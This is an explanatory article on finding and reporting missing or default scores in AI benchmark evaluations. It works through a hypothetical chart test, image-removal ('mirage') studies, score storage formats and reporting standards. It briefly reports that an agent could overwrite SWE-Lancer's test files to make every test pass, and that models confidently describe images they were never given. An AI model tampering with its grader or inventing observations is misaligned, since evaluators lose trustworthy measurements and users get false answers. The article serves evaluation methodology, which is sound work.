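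METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

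## How to detect and report missing data

METR could challenge Anthropic's reports because it had seen survey answers and examples that the public hadn't. An evaluator with a test's full records can find most of its missing values with six checks. The first three use only the results log, the next two require new runs, and the last requires people.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
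| 1. Reconcile the counts of planned, run, graded and averaged items | Items that never ran, crashed or dropped out of the average | Defaults stored as scores |
| 2. Look for spikes at default values | Failed graders that wrote 0, −1 or another fixed number | Defaults that match common real scores |
| 3. Compare missing rates across models | Losses that affect one model more than others | Faults that affect every model equally |
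| 4. Score empty, random and do-nothing outputs | Graders that give credit for nothing | Graders that accept fluent wrong answers |
| 5. Remove the input | Scores that don't depend on the image or document | Inputs that arrive damaged or mislabelled |
| 6. Grade a sample again and read transcripts | Grading errors and causes nobody expected | Rare faults outside the sample |

In a hypothetical test of 200 questions about charts, Model A answers in a few sentences, an AI judge marks each answer 1 or 0, and the program reports a score of 65.3%.

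### Checks on the results log

The evaluator planned 200 items, but six never launched and four of the 194 runs crashed. The reported score, 124/190, therefore averages only the 190 graded items. Evaluators should compare the items' names as well as the totals, because a duplicated row can make the total look correct when an item is missing.

On a fine-grained scale, a default score usually stands out. If 9% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 are exactly 0 and none are between 1 and 10, most of the zeros are probably defaults. On a pass-or-fail test, a 0 is a normal score, so the evaluator has to look at other columns, such as the judge's explanation or running time. In the example, 14 of the 66 zeros have no explanation. In those cases, the judge's reply contained no verdict, and the program stored 0.

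Items that every model passes or every model fails are also worth checking. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. They reported that this lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. That equals 13/46, the largest possible loss, so the figure implies that the agent would have passed every broken task. On CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, agents kept succeeding at one type of attack because they could reach the target server by a shortcut.

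The third check is to compare the rate of missing values across models. Model B answered the same 200 questions and has 3 missing values (1.5%), while A has 24 so far (12%). The difference is about four standard errors, too large to be chance. All 14 unreadable verdicts followed A's longest answers, which left the judge too little room to finish its reply. Dropping items with missing values would therefore remove A's longest answers from its score and almost nothing from B's.

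The same comparison works for retries. Inspect advises evaluators who rerun failed items to check that the results don't differ much from those of items that ran normally the first time.

### Empty, random and correct answers

Evaluators can test a scorer on outputs whose correct score they already know. Blank answers should normally get 0%, and random choices among k options should average 1/k. An agent that quits at once should fail any task that requires work, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on τ-bench.

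In the chart test, the judge passes blank answers on 8 of the 200 questions. The correct answer to those eight is that the chart doesn't contain the information, and the judge treats a blank reply as equivalent. Model A left three of them blank. Those three should count as failures, because the questions required the model to report that the information was missing. This correction lowers Model A's passes from 124 to 121.

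Grading known correct answers is just as useful, since they should score 100%. If they don't, the grader is rejecting correct answers or the task is broken. Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver for this check in their checklist.

None of these outputs would reveal that an agent can tamper with the grader. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming work, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the files without the password. The agent could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without solving any tasks.

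### Removing the input

A model can also produce a plausible answer about an image it never received. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, measured how much this affects test scores. They gave four leading models from 2025 the questions from six visual benchmarks, once with the images and once without. The second prompt didn't mention that anything was missing. They then calculated

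mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with medical tests near the top.

In a test called Phantom-0, Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 open questions in 20 categories, such as which type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, without attaching an image. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time instead of pointing out that the image was missing. With additional instructions of the kind that evaluators often use, most models described such details 90% to 100% of the time.

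Failed image uploads can lower a score too little for anyone to notice. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without. If 10% of the images failed to load, its score would fall by about 1.8 points, which an evaluator would probably mistake for noise.

The mirage score is flawed because it counts lucky guesses. Random guessing gets 50% on a yes-or-no test, so a model that scores 80% with images and guesses without them has a mirage score of 62.5%. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies gives a fairer score. MicroVQA has five options per question, so its chance level is about 20%.

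| Model on MicroVQA | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

Asadi and colleagues write that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. Their own counts of correct answers contradict this for Gemini-3-Pro, which gained 36.7 points from the images, though the counts may come from a different run. The effect clearly varies between models, so evaluators need to measure it for each one.

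Asadi and colleagues found stronger evidence that the wording of questions reveals the answers. They trained a small language model, which can't process images, on the text of ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. On questions held back from training, it beat the leading image-reading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which repairs a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. B-Clean left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, 514 of 2,000 in the medical test MedXpertQA-MM, and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro, a test of college subjects. MMMU-Pro's developers had already tried to remove questions that a text-only model could solve.

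B-Clean deletes too much. If three models guess blindly among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time, so the method would remove about half of a test that did require the images. It also keeps the questions that the models guessed wrong from the text, which helps explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the level of blind guessing.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on the two larger benchmarks, but they finished only 1.1 and 2.0 points apart, differences that chance could easily produce on tests of that size. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores can be used only to compare the models used for the cleaning. Publishing the scores with and without images would show the same problem without deleting anything.

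Evaluators should remove the image without telling the model. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they removed the image without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects. Developers often use this kind of prompt to find questions that don't need an image, so they probably miss some.

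A model whose score stays high after the images are removed may still use images when it has them, and answer from the text only when it doesn't. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each question's answers with and without the image, but its label is still a proxy, because nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) adds blank images, wrong images from the same field and unrelated images. The wrong images are useful because a model that relies on what it sees should change its answer or say that the image doesn't fit the question.

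In the chart test, model A passes 38% of the questions when given no charts, so a missing chart wouldn't cause an obvious failure. The evaluator therefore searches the records of what the program sent and finds five questions sent without a chart. A had passed two of them and failed three, and the evaluator records all five as missing values.

### Grading again and reading transcripts

The last check is to have a person or a different kind of grader regrade a random sample. A second AI judge from the same family may make the same mistakes as the first. NAAIMES recommends comparing automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample and reading transcripts, especially those with failed runs or odd outputs. On large tests, programs can search every transcript for refusal phrases and language models can look for subtler faults, but people should check a sample of their findings.

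In the example, a person marks 40 of the remaining 171 answers and agrees with every verdict, but the judge's true error rate could still be as high as 7%. Reading the answers is more productive, because one failed answer stops mid-sentence. A search for answers that reached the length limit finds four, including this one, all marked 0. The evaluator had set that limit to save money, not as part of the task, so these four are missing values as well.

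| After check | Passed | Failed | Missing | Score on valid items | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Counts | 124 | 66 | 10 | 65.3% | 62.0–67.0% |
| 2. Spikes | 124 | 52 | 24 | 70.5% | 62.0–74.0% |
| 3. Missing rates | 124 | 52 | 24 | 70.5% | 62.0–74.0% |
| 4. Empty answers | 121 | 55 | 24 | 68.8% | 60.5–72.5% |
| 5. Missing charts | 119 | 52 | 29 | 69.6% | 59.5–74.0% |
| 6. Transcripts | 119 | 48 | 33 | 71.3% | 59.5–76.0% |

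The bounds end up more than three times as wide as they were at the start, so a narrow interval may mean only that nobody looked for defaults.

Some of the gaps are easy to fill. The 14 answers without a verdict still exist, so the evaluator can grade them again with a higher length limit for the judge. If 10 of them pass, the bounds narrow to 64.5–74.0%. The other 19 items need new runs of the model.

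Many of these faults would have shown up in a pilot. NAAIMES advises evaluators to start with runs on part of the data and to compare early results with the developer's published scores. A large discrepancy may mean the company hosting the model has set it up badly.

### Storing a missing score

Once an evaluator finds a missing value, the file needs to represent it in a way that later programs won't treat as a score. The usual choices are a special number such as −1, the value NaN, and a separate validity flag. If four items have the results pass, fail, pass and missing, the average of the three valid scores is 0.67.

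| Stored as | Plain average | Test for "score at least 0.5" | Conversion to true or false in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | Fail | True, so a pass |
| NaN | NaN, or 0.67 if the software skips it | Fail | True, so a pass |
| 0 with a flag that the program ignores | 0.50 | Fail | False, so a fail |

A special number such as MT-Bench's −1 works only if every program that reads the scores treats it as missing and the number lies outside the scale. If a developer later changes the scale to run from −1 to 1, the old missing scores become the worst possible score.

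NaN is safer because it makes an ordinary sum NaN too, so someone notices. But some tools hide it. In Python, NumPy's ordinary mean returns NaN, while pandas, a library for working with tables, skips NaN by default. Checking whether NaN meets a pass mark returns false, so the missing score is silently counted as a failure. NaN can also disappear when a program saves scores as JSON, a file format that has no NaN. JavaScript writes it as the empty value `null`. If another JavaScript program then converts `null` to a number, it gets 0, and the missing score becomes a failing one.

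A flag can survive all of this and can also carry a reason, but it works only if every program reads it, so NeMo RL's draft repair would have needed changes to both the verifier and the trainer. It is safest to leave the score empty and include a flag and a reason. A program that ignores the flag then finds no score instead of a plausible 0.

A system can record missing scores correctly and still display them as zeros. In an evaluation module for Drupal, a system for building websites, a grader that doesn't apply to a question returns an empty score with no error flag, which correctly separates "not applicable" from "failed". But if no grader applies, each question shows a score of 0.00 when it should show a dash.

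### How Inspect records gaps

Inspect uses a combination of these methods. A scorer, its term for a grader, can do one of four things:

1. It returns a verdict, which counts in the average.
2. It raises an error, which Inspect stores with the sample. That scorer leaves no score.
3. It returns an unscored result, which Inspect stores as NaN with any reason and explanation, and leaves out of the average.
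4. It returns nothing, which leaves no entry at all and doesn't add to the count of unscored samples.

Inspect has five standard reason codes, which separate the tested model's failures from those of the grader.

| Code | Source of the failure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `invalid_response_format` | Tested model | The answer doesn't follow the required format |
| `refusal` | Tested model | The scorer detected a refusal |
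| `no_response` | Tested model | The reply is empty |
| `grader_failed` | AI judge | The judge gave no usable verdict |
| `scoring_failed` | Other scorer | The scorer produced no result |

The codes are optional, so a sample without one may still have failed. To measure coverage, an evaluator should compare the number of scored samples with the number planned, not with the sum of scored and unscored samples, which leaves out errors and missing entries. When a test repeats each item, the evaluator should count the individual attempts, because Inspect calculates its totals after combining them.

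A finished run can contain many errors. Inspect stops at the first error by default, but evaluators can set it to allow a certain number or share of errors, such as 10%. They can also set it to grade whatever a failed run left behind and never stop. The log then always ends with the status "success", no matter how many samples had errors.

If the whole program stops unexpectedly, for instance because of a power cut, Inspect can recover finished samples that it hadn't yet written to the log. It keeps them for three days, after which the evaluator has to run them again.

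In the chart test, Inspect's built-in judge would have labelled the 14 missing verdicts `grader_failed` instead of storing 0, and the four crashes would have appeared as errors. But the five answers without charts would still have received ordinary verdicts, because nothing in the scoring step failed. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, the guide for a collection of ready-made tests, recommends storing extra details with each sample, including the reason a run ended. If the file had included that reason, the evaluator could have found the four cut-off answers by filtering on it.

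### Omitted and not reached

School testing has dealt with these problems for decades. Large tests usually separate two kinds of blank answer. A question is "omitted" if the pupil skipped it and answered a later one, and "not reached" if it is part of an unbroken run of blanks at the end of the test. The pupil probably saw an omitted question and couldn't or wouldn't answer it, while a question that was not reached is more a sign of how fast the pupil worked.

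Testing programmes differ in how they score blank answers. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, counted both omitted and unreached items as wrong until 2012. From 2015 it still counted omitted items as wrong but treated unreached ones as if the pupil had never been given them. The main US national assessment, NAEP, gives an omitted multiple-choice question the credit expected from a random guess, such as 1/4 with four options.

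Whether blanks count as wrong can change a ranking. Suppose pupils in country A answer 80% of the questions and get 75% of those right, while pupils in country B answer every question and get 65% right. If blanks count as wrong, A scores 60% and B scores 65%, so B leads. If blanks are left out, A scores 75% and B still scores 65%, so A leads.

*Reframing rankings in educational assessments* (Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier, 2021, *Science*) examines this problem in PISA. According to the Freie Universität Berlin press release *Knowledge Alone Is Not Enough* (2021), the researchers used computer logs of the time pupils spent on each question to separate accuracy, speed and the number of questions answered. In some countries pupils worked carefully and answered fewer questions, while in others they finished quickly and made more mistakes. The countries' order can change depending on which of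 the three measures gets the most weight.

Pohl and colleagues suggest combining the different aspects into one score. People can dispute any set of weights, including the old rule's, which gives speed a weight that most readers never see. The same method would suit an AI agent that works through a list of tasks on a single budget of time or money. Tasks it skipped and tasks it never reached should have different codes, so that a reader who doesn't care about speed can recalculate the score.

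### Codes for essays that nobody can score

When essay markers can't mark a response normally, they can similarly record the reason with a condition code instead of giving a score. Smarter Balanced, a testing programme that several US states share, has codes for responses that are blank, too short, off topic or in a language the test doesn't accept.

The GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, gives a 0 to an off-topic essay or a string of random keystrokes, but reports a blank essay as "NS" (no score). Each university can then decide whether to treat a blank essay as a 0.

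An AI judge could use the same codes. If it can return "blank" or "off topic" instead of a rating, the evaluator can decide later how to score each code without running the judge again.

### Documents that nobody judged

In tests of search engines, nobody can read every document, so assessors usually judge only those that a set of earlier systems ranked highly. Every other document is traditionally treated as irrelevant, so a new search engine gets no credit for finding good documents that the earlier systems missed.

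Buckley and Voorhees proposed a measure called bpref in 2004 that ignores unjudged documents. With R judged relevant documents and N judged irrelevant ones, the widely used version is

bpref = (1/R) · Σ (1 − b / min(R, N))

The sum runs over the relevant documents the system found. For each one, b is the number of judged irrelevant documents ranked above it, capped at R.

Suppose a query has two judged relevant documents and two judged irrelevant ones, and a system returns these five results:

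| Rank | Judgment |
|---|---|
| 1 | Relevant |
| 2 | None |
| 3 | Irrelevant |
| 4 | Relevant |
| 5 | None |

The document at rank 1 has no irrelevant document above it and contributes 1. The document at rank 4 has one irrelevant document above it and contributes 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Bpref is therefore 0.75. The share of relevant documents in the top five is 40% under the traditional rule, but it would be 80% if both unjudged documents were relevant.

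Bpref removes the penalty for finding new documents, but a system could also put 50 useless unjudged documents at the top of its list without changing its bpref. Researchers therefore also report judged@k, the share of the top k results that have a judgment. In this example, judged@5 is 3/5 = 60%. If one system has a judged@10 of 98% and another has 55%, comparing them is unreliable with any measure, and researchers should first judge more of the second system's results.

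Judged@k is more informative than overall coverage because it measures coverage where gaps affect the result. AI evaluators could do the same by reporting coverage separately for the tasks that matter most, such as the hardest ones or those closest to a safety threshold.

### What current AI standards require

Published standards for AI evaluation cover related topics more fully than missing data. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the guidance as voluntary, with three parts on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, and suitably qualified claims.

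A confidence interval measures only sampling error, so it doesn't replace a report on missing items. Model A scored 71.3% on the 167 valid items out of 200, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 78%. If all 33 missing items were failures, its score on the full 200 would be 59.5%, which is below that interval.

The NAAIMES guidance, which builds on the NIST draft, tells evaluators to keep full logs from both the tested model and the judge, and to sort failures into categories. An outsider could work out the coverage from those logs. But the guidance has no rule for how failed items should affect the score, and interpreting results is outside its scope.

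*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28-question summary checklist covers the number of test items, the number of runs, the measures of uncertainty, and which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. One question is about which safeguards were active during testing. The answer helps readers judge whether refusals lowered the score.

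The summary checklist has no separate question about crashed, excluded or ungraded items. A developer could correctly report "200 items" and a score of 71.3% without mentioning that 33 items had no valid score. This matters most in a test of dangerous capabilities, where counting crashes as failures makes a model look safer. If a developer can't publish the details for security reasons, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body and including its statement in the report. Developers could do the same with a list of excluded tasks.

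Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends detecting interruptions in outside services and stopping the evaluation when they occur. Its 13 reporting items include the score of a trivial agent, guidance for interpreting scores despite known flaws, and evidence on how much those flaws affect the results. A careful developer could report errors and exclusions as part of that evidence, but no item requires their counts.

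A standard could require evaluations to report the number of planned items, the number with a valid score, and the number missing for each cause. This would be a small addition, since most evaluation software already has this information when the run ends.

### A model results line

For the chart test, a complete report fits in a few lines:

> Model A passed 119 of 167 valid items on the chart test (71.3%). We planned 200 items, so coverage was 83.5%. Of the 33 missing items, 14 got no verdict from the judge, 6 were not run, 5 were missing because the chart was not sent, 4 crashed, and 4 were cut off by our length limit. We counted 3 blank replies as failures. The worst-case bounds are 59.5% if every missing item failed and 76.0% if every one passed.

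The line about blank replies matters because another evaluator might have counted them as missing. A reader who disagrees with any of these choices can recalculate the score with a different one. For example, counting the four cut-off answers as failures gives 119/171 = 69.6% and lowers the upper bound to 74.0%.

The main objection to such reports is that the bounds are often too wide to rank models. Model B passed 142 questions, failed 55 and has 3 missing values, so its bounds are 71.0–72.5%. Model A's bounds contain this whole range, so a company choosing between the two has to pick one without knowing which is better.

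The objection is correct about the bounds, which assume that A could have failed or passed every missing question, when neither is likely. Adding a break-even figure makes the bounds more useful. If B would have failed its three missing questions, A beats B only if it would have passed at least 24 of its own 33, or 73%. If B would have passed all three, A needs 27, or 82%. A passed 71% of its valid questions, so B is slightly favoured unless A's missing questions were easier than the rest. Readers can use this judgment and see that it depends on those 33 questions.

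Rerunning the missing items is better where possible. B certainly leads on these 200 questions once its passes exceed A's passes plus A's remaining missing items. So when two models differ by three points, the trailing model must have less than 3% of its items missing for their bounds not to overlap. Evaluators who want to rank close competitors can set that limit before they start.

Sampling error may also make precise ranks unjustified. With about 200 questions per model, sampling error alone gives the difference between A and B a margin of error of roughly nine points. Even with full coverage, a one-point gap on this test would have been too small to show which model reads charts better in general.
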